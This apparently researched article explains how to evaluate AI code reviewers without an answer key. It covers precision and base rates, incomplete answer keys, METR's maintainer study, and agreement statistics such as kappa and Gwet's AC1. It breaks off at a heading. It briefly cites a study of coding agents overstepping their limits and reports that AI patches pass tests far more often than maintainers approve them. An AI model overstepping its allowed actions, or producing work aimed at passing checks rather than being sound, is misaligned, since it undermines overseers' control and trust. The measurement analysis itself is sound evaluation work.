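# Measuring AI code and design reviewers when there is no answer key

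## What a reviewer can get wrong, and why there is no answer key

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a proposed change to a program before it is merged into the shared codebase. On GitHub and similar platforms, the change is submitted as a pull request, a set of edits that others can comment on before someone merges it. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. A team decides which changes to review first, and the reviewer gathers background on what changed and why. The reviewer then checks the logic, the project's conventions and the risk of new faults, and leaves comments. The author revises the change, and the cycle repeats until the reviewer accepts it.

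Design review examines a plan, such as an architecture document, the interface between two services, or the layout of a screen, mostly before anyone writes the code. *Chapter 9 Code Review*, part of Google's book *Software Engineering at Google*, separates it from code review. Engineers circulate design proposals, debate them in dedicated meetings and perhaps build prototypes, and the later code review is not the place to reopen those decisions. The two still overlap, since *What to look for in a code review*, a page in Google's public guide for reviewers, puts the overall design of the change at the top of its list. The distinction matters for measurement because running a program will sometimes expose a bug, while a claim that a design is flawed is usually a prediction about software that doesn't exist yet.

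AI reviewers mostly produce findings, which are comments that each describe one supposed problem. For example, Anthropic's Code Review posts findings on the relevant lines with a severity tag, and according to Anthropic's documentation, they neither approve nor block the change. Anthropic runs the tool on nearly all of its own pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This figure doesn't measure how many comments were right or how much the reviewer missed.

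An AI reviewer can also give a verdict, to approve or to block. GitHub's reviewer, Copilot, gained the ability to approve in September 2026. By default, its reviews do not count toward a project's required approvals, according to GitHub's documentation. Administrators can change this. They can allow approvals across an organisation or in a single repository, and can restrict them to chosen file paths, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

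A reviewer's feedback may be the last a change receives even without that setting. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) collected 518,000 merged pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed. In more than half of them, no person commented or committed anything after the tool's review. The public record doesn't show whether the developers read the review and found nothing worth doing or never opened it.

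### Four outcomes, five rates

Suppose we knew whether each change contained a serious bug or was sound. The reviewer either flags a change or lets it pass. Flagging a buggy change is a true positive, and flagging a sound one is a false positive, or false alarm. Passing a sound change is a true negative, and passing a buggy one is a false negative, or miss. Misses are hard to count because nothing marks them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a developer survey in which the most frequent problem with AI review was incompleteness, with 54% of respondents saying that the comments failed to catch important issues at least half the time. Those developers could report only the misses that somebody eventually noticed.

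Suppose the reviewer checks 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a serious bug. It flags 80% of the buggy changes and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a serious bug | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Sound | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from these counts.

- Base rate: the share of changes that hold a real problem before anyone reviews them. Here 50/1,000, or 5%.
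- Recall: the share of the real problems that the reviewer finds. 40/50, or 80%.
- False-positive rate: the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly flags. 95/950, or 10%.
- Specificity: the share of sound changes that the reviewer correctly lets pass. 855/950, or 90%. It always equals one minus the false-positive rate.
- Precision: the share of the reviewer's flags that are right. 40/135, or about 30%.

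So a reviewer that wrongly flags only one sound change in ten is still wrong about seven flags in ten. Sound changes outnumber buggy ones by 19 to 1, and a small fraction of a large group swamps a large fraction of a small one. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, and the relation is

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

If r and f stay fixed and only the base rate changes, the reviewer's precision is 7.5% at a base rate of 1%, 67% at 20%, and 89% on a test set where half the changes are buggy. A precision figure from one codebase therefore does not apply to another, nor does one from a benchmark apply to daily work, unless the share of bad changes is similar in both.

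For a reviewer that approves changes by itself, the "Passed" column matters most. Of the 865 changes that passed, ten contain a bug. That is about 1.2%, down from 5% with no review. Whether 1.2% is tolerable depends on how much harm a bug would do. But calculating this rate requires the recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate, and a team that has just installed a reviewer doesn't know any of them.

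Guides for buyers of these tools often confuse two of the rates. Sood's *What Level of False Positives Is Acceptable in AI Code Review*, a page from the vendor CodeAnt AI, defines the false-positive rate as one minus precision. That is the share of flags that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. In the table above it is 70%, while the false-positive rate is 10%. Later, the page gives the formula as false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives, "or FP% of total flags", which is a different quantity. The page's cost estimates are also inconsistent about what the rate is a percentage of. One takes 10% of 250 weekly comments to get 25 false flags, and another takes 15% of 50 weekly pull requests to get 7.5.

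A competitor's glossary entry, DeepSource's *What is False Positive Rate?*, gives the correct formula and a useful example but doesn't do the division. In the example, a scanner checks 1,000 code patterns, 100 of them vulnerable, and flags 120, of which 80 are real. The false-positive rate is the 40 false flags divided by the 900 non-vulnerable patterns, or 4.4%. The share of flags that are false, which is one minus precision, is 40/120, or 33%. The same entry then suggests that security teams may tolerate 10–20% false positives. By its own formula, 20% would mean 180 false alarms against 80 real finds in that example, so the range presumably refers to the share of flags. Anyone who reads "5% false positives" on a sales page has to find out whether that is 5% of the non-vulnerable code or 5% of the flags.

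For most AI reviewers, there is no good way to count true negatives, the places where the reviewer was right not to comment. A pattern scanner works through a fixed list of things to check, so the number it correctly left alone is definite. A reviewer that writes free text could have commented on any line, function, missing test or pair of files that no longer fit together, so its false-positive rate depends on which unit is counted. If it makes one mistaken comment on a sound change of 200 lines in 10 functions, the rate is 0.5% per line, 10% per function and 100% per change. Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither uses true negatives.

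The usual remedy is to count whole changes, as the 1,000-change example did. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 pull requests in which review led to a substantive change and 500 "Clean-PRs" in which it led to none, all from popular Python projects. Any comment on a clean pull request counts as a false alarm. To keep hidden bugs out of the clean half, the team removed pull requests that the SZZ algorithm linked to later bug fixes. SZZ traces a fix back to the change that last touched the repaired lines, and the team concedes that it misses some bugs and draws some false links. A pull request is therefore "clean" if review led to no substantive change and SZZ has so far traced no later fix back to it.

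Counting this way is also coarse. A sound change counts as one false alarm whether the reviewer makes one bad remark on it or nine, and a reviewer that flags a buggy change for the wrong reason still gets a true positive. Zeng and colleagues therefore base their main scores on matching each finding against the known problems, and they count a finding as false if it matches none of them. The best combination of tool and model in their tests, which used models from 2025, reached 17% precision. Some of the other 83% of findings were surely wrong, but some may have been correct and missing from the list of known problems.

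### Why the list of true problems is missing

One set of 50 pull requests shows how hard such a list is to complete. The vendor Greptile compiled the first answer key, its rival Augment Code revised it, and Zhang and colleagues then corrected and extended it to 136 issues. Each revision added real issues that the previous version had missed, with no sign of convergence. Zhang and colleagues then took the 20 AI tools' comments that matched nothing in the key and grouped the similar ones. In 41 groups, equivalent to about 30% of the size of the key, at least three independent families of tools had raised the same concern.

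Tools with similar training can share a mistake, so their agreement suggests that a finding is right but doesn't prove it. But when the researchers inspected the top groups by hand, many described real bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools had reported and a vulnerability that would let an attacker inject scripts into a web page. Others were minor issues that the annotators may have left out on purpose. Some entries in the answer key also looked doubtful. One listed a method with no implementation as a problem, though the pull request's author had confirmed that the design was intentional.

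Gaps like these lower measured precision, because valid comments count as false alarms. Zhang and colleagues add that they raise measured recall, because the list of issues to find is too short. The effect on recall is less certain. A tool that finds 60 of the 136 listed issues has a recall of 44%. If all 41 extra groups are real and the tool found 30 of them, its recall is 51%, so the shorter list understated it. Problems that no tool or annotator has noticed would lower the tool's true recall, but no one knows how many there are.

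Some bugs surface only once the software is in use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built 1,000 review tasks from public repositories, some around bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge and some around bugs that people reported and fixed afterwards. The original review missed the late bugs, so an answer key made from its comments would not contain them. The late bugs also seem harder to find, as the best AI agent named 64.2% of them within its top five comments, compared with 79.6% of the early ones. The benchmark still includes only bugs that somebody found and fixed, and Yang and colleagues present it as a test of recall on known bugs. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also measures recall, scoring AI reviewers by how many of 882 reference comments they recover. It omits precision because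 a comment outside the reference set may still be valid.

What counts as a problem can also depend on the codebase. Jai (2026) points out in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* that a security vulnerability either has an entry in the public catalogue or does not, though vulnerabilities exist before anyone catalogues them. A missing check for an absent value is less clear-cut because it can be a bug in one codebase and a deliberate choice in another. Jai writes for DeepSource, which tried to derive an answer key automatically from past reviews and bug fixes and found the signal too noisy. Under Sood's labelling rules, a violation of documented team standards counts as a real issue and a suggestion that contradicts team conventions counts as a false positive, so the same comment on the same code can get opposite labels at two companies.

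An outside annotator usually cannot see those conventions. Zhang and colleagues treat the usefulness of a comment as partly a private judgement by the person who wrote the change, who knows the project's priorities and may already know about the issue. Yang and colleagues found that the performance of AI agents fell by as much as 25.5% on a large company's proprietary code, where confirming a bug more often requires knowledge of the project. Outside experts hired to label that code would presumably have the same difficulty.

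Two competent reviews of the same change can differ and both be sound. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives this as a reason why comparison with a reference text suits code review badly. Zeng and colleagues asked human experts to pick the better review in each of 1,000 pairs, then compared their choices with the rankings given by BLEU, a score based on overlapping words. BLEU agreed with the experts less often than chance would. AI models also differ in the issues they find. In the answer key of *AACR-Bench* (2026), only 11 comments came from three models at once, while a significant portion came from a single model. Human reviewers disagree too, which limits how far any one person's list of issues can serve as the truth.

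Enough expert time might overcome some of this, but the amount needed is large. At Tencent, developers check every alarm from the company's static analysers, programs that search code for faults without running it. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that this takes 10 to 20 minutes per alarm and that more than 76% of the alarms were false. At 15 minutes each, checking 1,000 alarms takes 250 hours and measures only precision.

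To measure recall, someone has to check what the reviewer did not flag. In the 1,000-change example, that means reading about 86 unflagged changes for every missed bug, and a random sample of 100 unflagged changes would contain no missed bugs about three times in ten. Zeng and colleagues had five graduate students check 2,000 pull requests, with two people on each and a discussion of every disagreement. But the students were mainly verifying problems that a language model had already extracted from the review discussions, which is much less work than searching the code afresh.

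Researchers have not agreed on a way around this. Khan and colleagues surveyed 99 papers from 2015 to 2025, 58 from before large language models and 41 since, and sorted their work into 18 tasks. The newer work concentrates on peer review itself, meaning finding and explaining problems, which accounts for nearly 60% of recent datasets. Datasets about understanding a change, such as by tracing what else it affects, fell from 14 to one. The resources are scattered and vary widely in design. Most evaluations compare a model's output with a stored reference. Khan and colleagues call this kind of matching "shallow", since a suggested fix can score well and still fail to compile. They want benchmarks to build and run the suggested code. That would expose bad fixes, but it would do little to supply the missing list of bugs, because a program can compile, pass all its tests and still contain bugs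 that no test covers.

Commercial benchmarks are worse. By Jai's count in February 2026, every vendor that had published a benchmark ranked first in its own. Jai acknowledges that DeepSource has published one too. Greptile reported that its tool found 82% of the bugs in its 50 pull requests. Augment Code later tested the same tool on pull requests from the same five repositories, using what it described as an expanded and corrected answer key, and the tool scored 45%.

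## METR's maintainers: how far reviewers agree, and how to measure it

Teams usually build answer keys from past human decisions, such as whether a project merged a change or what a reviewer asked its author to fix. If another competent reviewer would have decided differently, the key partly reflects who did the review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured this disagreement between reviewers in March 2026 while mainly investigating whether AI-written code that passes a benchmark's tests would satisfy the software's maintainers.

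The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a set of code edits) for each issue, and an automated grader runs tests on the result. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written for 95 of the issues. METR's counts by model add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the grader rejects good patches. It found that the grader had done so on only one of 27 issues.

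The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR told them some patches came from humans, but not which ones. They could not run the projects' usual automated checks because the patches applied to old versions of the code, but they knew the patches had passed tests. METR asked them not to penalise a patch for lacking its own tests.

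METR mixed 47 human-written patches, which the same projects had already merged, in with the AI patches. The maintainers approved 32 of them (68%). On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. So at least half of the 15 rejected patches were close to mergeable, and METR concludes that personal judgement matters in the final steps before approval.

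### What dividing by 68% assumes

Averaged over the five models, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers approved. METR considers this comparison unfair to the AI because maintainers approved only 68% of even the human patches that had already been merged. It therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. This reduces the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and maintainers approved about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment.

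The division rests on a simple model of maintainers' mistakes. Take only the patches that passed the tests, and let q be the share that really deserve merging. Maintainers approve a deserving patch with probability s and an undeserving one with probability f. The approval rate is then

a = q·s + (1 − q)·f.

Dividing a by 0.68 gives q only if maintainers approve 68% of good patches (s = 0.68) and no bad ones (f = 0). In METR's data a is about 0.395, so under these assumptions q is 58%. If maintainers also approved one bad patch in ten, q would be (0.395 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 51%, and the gap would widen to about 28 points. METR's side check suggests that maintainers seldom approve patches that fail the tests, but bad patches that pass the tests must be harder to catch.

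The value of s is also doubtful, because METR measured it on human patches and applied it to AI ones. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised code already in their project. If so, 68% is too high, the correction is too small, and the true gap is under 24 points. Projects may also have become stricter since they merged these patches. Some of the 15 rejections would then be correct by current standards, and the correction would be too large.

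The baseline is also uncertain because the sample is small. With 32 approvals out of 47, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out, and varying the baseline over that range moves the gap between roughly 15 and 29 points. So the gap is real under METR's model of the errors, but its size is uncertain. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, but only one pytest maintainer took part, so no one can tell whether the project or the person was strict.

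The size of the gap is also weak evidence about current agents, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and each agent had one attempt, with no chance to revise after feedback as a human contributor would. The 68% is more widely useful because it is about the human reviewers.

### Correcting for chance

METR's 68% is how often maintainers today agreed with the project's earlier decision. No two maintainers reviewed the same patch, so the study doesn't show how far they agree with one another. An agreement rate is also hard to interpret alone, because two reviewers who approve nearly everything will mostly agree even if neither reads the code.

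Suppose one reviewer approves a share p₁ of changes and another approves a share p₂, and their verdicts are unrelated. They both approve p₁p₂ of the changes and both reject (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of them. The agreement expected by chance is therefore

pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Let pₒ be the agreement that they actually reach. It exceeds chance by pₒ − pₑ, while perfect agreement would exceed chance by 1 − pₑ. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the ratio of the two:

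kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

The projects had merged all 47 of METR's reference patches, so p₁ is 1. The maintainers approved 68% of them, so p₂ is 0.68. Chance agreement is 1 × 0.68 + 0 × 0.32, or 0.68, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. It would still be zero if the maintainers had approved 95% of the patches, because when one side's verdict never varies, the other side can't agree with it more often than chance predicts. The numbers would be the same if the maintainers had chosen at random which 68% of the patches to approve.

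Kappa is zero here because METR sampled only merged patches, so it does not show whether the maintainers judged well or badly. Measuring how well reviewers separate good changes from bad ones requires a sample that includes both. Suppose METR had added human patches that the projects had rejected, giving 50 of each kind. If the maintainers approved 68% of the merged patches and 20% of the rejected ones, agreement would be 74% and kappa 0.48. If they approved 68% of both, kappa would be zero. The published 68% approval rate for merged patches is consistent with both cases.

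The same thing happens in other fields. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the outputs of an AI pipeline, and kappa was 0.000 on the subsets where one of them always chose the more common label. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although the two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. The second 0.00 can only be a convention, because if both raters gave every model the same score, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is zero divided by zero.

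### When reviewers approve almost everything

Kappa can also be low when both reviewers' verdicts vary but one verdict is rare. In code review, the rare verdict is usually the one that matters. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 changes.

| | Reviewer B approves | Reviewer B flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A approves | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Reviewer A flags | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

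The two reviewers agree on 90% of the changes. Each approves 95%, so they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, or the prevalence problem.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different chance term. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* explains his objection that kappa's chance term can approach 1 when verdicts are lopsided, although in his view it should never exceed 0.5. His coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but uses 2p(1 − p) for chance agreement, where p is the two reviewers' average approval rate. Here p is 0.95, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

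The same 100 changes give 90% raw agreement, a kappa of −0.05 and an AC1 of 0.89. The 90% is how often the verdicts match, which would help someone estimate how many disputes a team would have to settle. The kappa gives no evidence that the reviewers respond to the same faults, and the table shows that they flagged ten changes between them but never the same one. The AC1 is high mostly because both reviewers approved most of the changes. Two reviewers who each flagged 5% of changes at random would on average agree on 90.5% of them and get an AC1 of about 0.90, slightly higher than this pair's.

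That is a serious drawback if the aim is to learn whether reviewers can find bugs. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue for AC1 when one category dominates. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, are more cautious, noting that AC1 can be positive even when raters decide independently, and that the chance term in any of these coefficients comes from a model rather than from observation. They advise researchers to choose the main coefficient in advance and to publish the raw agreement, how common each label is and at least one alternative coefficient. They also recommend looking separately at agreement on positive cases. For the pair above, this is twice the number of changes both reviewers flagged, divided by the total number of flags, or 0 out of 10.

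Researchers who use AI judges (models that assess other systems' output) often run into the prevalence problem. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), AI judges and humans checked whether coding agents had overstepped their limits. For one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.85 across five measures, and the paper attributes the low values largely to the rarity of violations. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) interprets a similar result less favorably. Its three AI evaluators had an average kappa of 0.118. On one category, they agreed often only because they nearly always answered "false", and they did not agree on which answers deserved a "true".

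When the task is to find rare problems, it is safer to read a low kappa as real disagreement between reviewers. A low kappa is harmless if there was nothing to find. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five AI judges sorted prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. In one collection, the consensus label for all 320 prompts was "code", and average agreement was 98.9%. Kappa is uninformative there because the collection had no second category. But when reviewers flag different changes, a low kappa reflects a real disagreement.

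### More reviewers, missing reviews and margins of error

Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers. For more than two, the usual choice is Fleiss' kappa, which uses the share of reviewer pairs that agree on each change. If four of five reviewers approve, six of the ten pairs agree, so the change scores 60%. The average over all changes is pₒ. Chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the approval rate over all verdicts. Because Fleiss' kappa pools the verdicts, the same people don't have to review every change, but every change must have the same number of reviews.

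That requirement is awkward because reviewers skip items. *Code as a Weapon* could compute Fleiss' kappa on only 6,552 of its 6,675 prompts because one judge's provider refused the rest. Krippendorff's alpha allows such gaps and uses every item with at least two ratings. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can also give a disagreement between "low" and "critical" severity more weight than one between "low" and "medium", which plain Fleiss' kappa cannot do.

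Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, compared Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha in simulations. With complete data, the two were practically identical. The researchers then deleted half the ratings at random and, for Fleiss' kappa, dropped every item with a missing rating. Kappa's estimates were off by more than 20%, while alpha's stayed within 1%. But reviews are seldom missing at random, and if people skip the hardest changes, alpha will be misleading too.

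All these coefficients require reviewers to judge the same fixed set of items. They can't be applied directly when reviewers each write their own list of problems, because nobody records the problems that both left out.

The choice of coefficient can matter more than the data. METR's merged patches and the pair of reviewers above are two examples. With only two verdicts per change, Fleiss' kappa is the same as Scott's pi, an older statistic.

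| | METR's 47 merged patches | Two reviewers, 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 68% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | −0.05 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

Any of these figures also needs a confidence interval, which researchers usually obtain by bootstrapping. From N reviewed changes, a program draws N at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the verdicts on each change it draws, recomputes the coefficient, and repeats this, say, 1,000 times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Zapf and colleagues found that these intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, especially with 200 items. They advise against using the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa, because its intervals missed the true value too often, even with 1,000 items.

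Bootstrapping can't make up for events missing from the sample. In the 100-change example, the two reviewers never flagged the same change, so no resample can contain a shared flag, and the entire interval for kappa lies at or below zero. If one of each reviewer's five flags had been on the same change, kappa would have been +0.16. Two reviewers who each flagged 5% of changes at random would have no flag in common in about three out of four such samples. When only a handful of changes are flagged, a hundred changes are too few to establish whether reviewers agree more than they would by chance.

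The resampling also has to match what varied in the study. METR resampled individual patches, although several patches often addressed the same issue and four people made all the decisions. Its intervals therefore don't account for how four other maintainers might have decided.

### Why "substantial" agreement means little

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using the statisticians Landis and Koch's scale. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

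Kappa depends on the mix of buggy and sound changes as well as on the reviewers. In the table below, two reviewers each flag 80% of buggy changes and 10% of sound ones, and their errors are unrelated. Only the share of buggy changes differs between columns.

| | 50% of changes buggy | 5% of changes buggy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 75% | 81% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 ("moderate") | 0.20 ("slight") |
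| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 ("moderate") | 0.76 ("substantial") |

The reviewers have not changed, but kappa has dropped by two labels on the scale and AC1 has risen by one. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* gives a real case in which two clinicians' diagnoses scored 0.565 on kappa ("moderate") and 0.757 on AC1 ("substantial"). Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, say that the scale is inappropriate for AC1 and that kappa values from different studies cannot be reliably compared. A vendor that advertises "substantial agreement with human reviewers" has told buyers very little unless it also names the coefficient and says how many of the changes were bad.

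### Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong

Suppose 10 of 100 changes contain a bug, and five of those bugs appear only when two processes run at the same time. Two AI reviewers built on the same model both flag the five ordinary bugs and miss the five timing bugs. They agree on every change, so kappa and AC1 are both 1, but each reviewer's recall is 50%.

Something similar may explain the strong agreement that researchers often find among AI judges. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three AI models and three human examiners graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Average kappa among the models was 0.71, about one and a half times the humans' figure. But most of the difference in the groups' overall agreement came from three answers on a point the regulations don't cover. Without those answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79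 for the models and 0.73 for the humans. The models agreed with one another more than the humans did on the three contested answers, but that doesn't show that the models were right.

Disagreement is more informative about accuracy. If each patch has one correct verdict, then whenever two reviewers disagree, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of patches on which they disagree. In METR's data that share is 32%, so the original decisions and the new ones must have an average error rate of at least 16%. Used as an answer key, at least one of the two sets would have 16% or more of its labels wrong, though the figures don't show which. This reasoning fails if some patches have no single correct verdict, which is a reasonable view given how many of the rejected patches were near misses, but in that case no complete answer key exists.

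Unlike disagreement, agreement between reviewers sets no lower limit on their errors. Two reviewers who always agree could be right every time or wrong every time. To estimate error rates from votes, researchers have to assume something about how the reviewers' mistakes are related.

### Testing whether an AI can stand in for a panel member

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to check, without knowing the correct answers, whether an AI judge agrees with a panel of people as well as the panel's own members do. An annotator is anyone who labels items, here a maintainer who approves or rejects patches. Kappa alone is not enough for this check, because it measures agreement within a group and has no built-in threshold for replacing one of its members.

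The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. It sets each person aside in turn. Say the maintainers are Ana, Ben and Chloe, and Ana is set aside. For each patch, the test counts how many of the other two agree with the AI and how many agree with Ana. Suppose that, over 100 patches, the AI has more agreement on 12, Ana has more on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the AI does at least as well as Ana on 82% of patches, and Ana does at least as well as the AI on 88%.

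The AI can do worse than Ana and still "win" against her, provided it trails by less than a set margin, ε, and a t-test shows that the result is unlikely to be luck. The margin reflects that people cost more than AI. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. In this example the AI trails by 0.06. With ε at 0.2, the t-statistic is −2.6 and the AI wins. With ε at 0.1, it is −0.7 and the AI doesn't win. The procedure repeats this test for Ben and Chloe and adjusts for having made three comparisons. The AI passes if it wins against at least half the panel.

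Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, none of them about code review. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. They warn that a weak panel is easy to match, so anyone who runs the test should also publish how much the humans agreed with one another.

For code review, the margin is a bigger problem. Suppose all three maintainers flag the same five changes out of 100, and the AI approves everything. The AI loses to each maintainer on five changes and ties on 95, so it trails by 0.05. The expert margin is 0.2, so the AI passes easily without catching any bugs. A team testing a reviewer would need either a far smaller margin or the modified version that Calderon and colleagues offer for lopsided labels.

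*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) is a successor that avoids this failure. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's, and checks how far Krippendorff's alpha for the panel falls. The permitted fall is 10% of the humans' own disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − their alpha). If three maintainers agree perfectly, no fall is permitted, so the AI that approves everything fails. The human reviewers also no longer have to label all the same items, which suits open-source projects, where few maintainers would review everything.

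Across 20 datasets, AI judges passed in 35% of the combinations that Omar and colleagues tried, or 47% when each judge used its best prompt. On one image dataset with trustworthy labels, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the humans passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is weak when people barely agree, because the permitted fall is then large. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

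Neither test can detect a mistake that the whole panel shares. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always reproduces the majority vote gets the best possible score on their test. An AI that spots a real bug that Ana, Ben and Chloe all missed therefore scores lower for it.

Neither test would work on METR's reviews, because only one maintainer judged each patch. Omar and colleagues' version would need three human verdicts on each of about 100 patches. It would probably need more patches than that, because the test requires more items when reviewers choose between only two verdicts.

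## CodeRabbit: using developers' replies as labels

METR had to recruit maintainers to get its verdicts, and the tests for replacing a panel member need several people to label each item. An AI reviewer already in daily use gets reactions from developers without that effort. They fix some of the problems it reports, dispute others and ignore the rest, and much of this is recorded.

Google used such reactions to manage Tricorder, a platform that ran about 30 automatic checkers on proposed changes and posted their warnings as review comments. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues noted in *Tricorder* (2015) that people who write checkers use "false positive" to mean an incorrect warning, while developers use it for any warning they did not want to see. Google adopted the developers' meaning and defined an "effective false positive" as any warning that the user chooses not to act on. A correct warning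 that nobody acts on therefore counts as false, while an incorrect one doesn't if the developer makes the suggested edit because it makes the code easier to read.

The rate that Google actually calculated was narrower. Anyone could click "Not useful" on a warning, reviewers could click "Please fix", and authors could click "Apply fix". The not-useful rate was

Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix).

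Google put a checker on probation if its rate was 10% or more, and might switch it off if the rate was above 25%. The rate across all checkers was about 5% in late 2014.

This formula leaves out every warning that nobody clicked on, although the definition would count many of them as false. On an average day Tricorder produced 93,000 warnings, of which 716 got a "Please fix" and 48 a "Not useful". Ignoring the rarer "Apply fix" clicks, the formula gives 48 out of 764, or 6.3%. Dividing by all 93,000 warnings instead gives 0.05%, and counting every warning without a "Please fix" as false gives 99.2%. That last figure is certainly too high, because Tricorder hid most warnings by default (they concerned lines the author hadn't changed) and many developers fixed problems in their own editors without clicking anything. Google couldn't measure how many warnings anyone had looked at.

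### Do false alarms drive developers away?

Google was strict about false positives because its developers had largely abandoned earlier tools. The makers of Coverity, a commercial static analyser, had warned of a similar problem in 2010. *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, by Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, summarises their point that developers start to ignore a tool once they perceive more than 30% of its warnings as false. This is often called alert fatigue, and it can reinforce itself because people who distrust a tool are quicker to dismiss its correct warnings too.

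The evidence for the warning is mostly experience rather than experiment. Coverity's 30% came from dealing with customers. At Google, only 35 developers ran the command-line version of FindBugs, a bug finder for Java, in 2014, and 20 of them ran it once. But Sadowski and colleagues also blame poor integration with developers' work and problems of scale, so they can't say how much of the decline was due to false alarms. Facebook's experience suggests that timing matters a great deal, even when accuracy stays the same. Luo and colleagues at Amazon report that Facebook's developers fixed about 20% of findings that arrived separately, for example through an issue tracker, and over 70% when the same findings appeared during code review.

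Other developers put up with a lot of noise. O'Callahan (2017) described people in various projects "ploughing through reams of false positives" in case some of the reports were real. That is an anecdote too, but checking so many reports is worth the time if the bugs are serious enough.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for this trade-off, which they used in designing OpenAI's Codex reviewer. Let p be the probability that a comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the damage done by a false alarm. The comment is worth posting if

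p·S − V − (1 − p)·F > 0, or equivalently p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does damage equivalent to another 10 minutes. If a bug would waste 100 minutes later, a comment about it is worthwhile when it has at least an 18% chance of being right. If the bug would waste 1,000 minutes, a 2% chance is enough. A comment about a typo that would waste five minutes isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to be right. So no single false-alarm rate suits every tool, and 30% is better treated as one company's rule of thumb. OpenAI accepted lower recall in exchange for higher precision, reasoning that developers bypass noisy tools.

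### What developers told CodeRabbit

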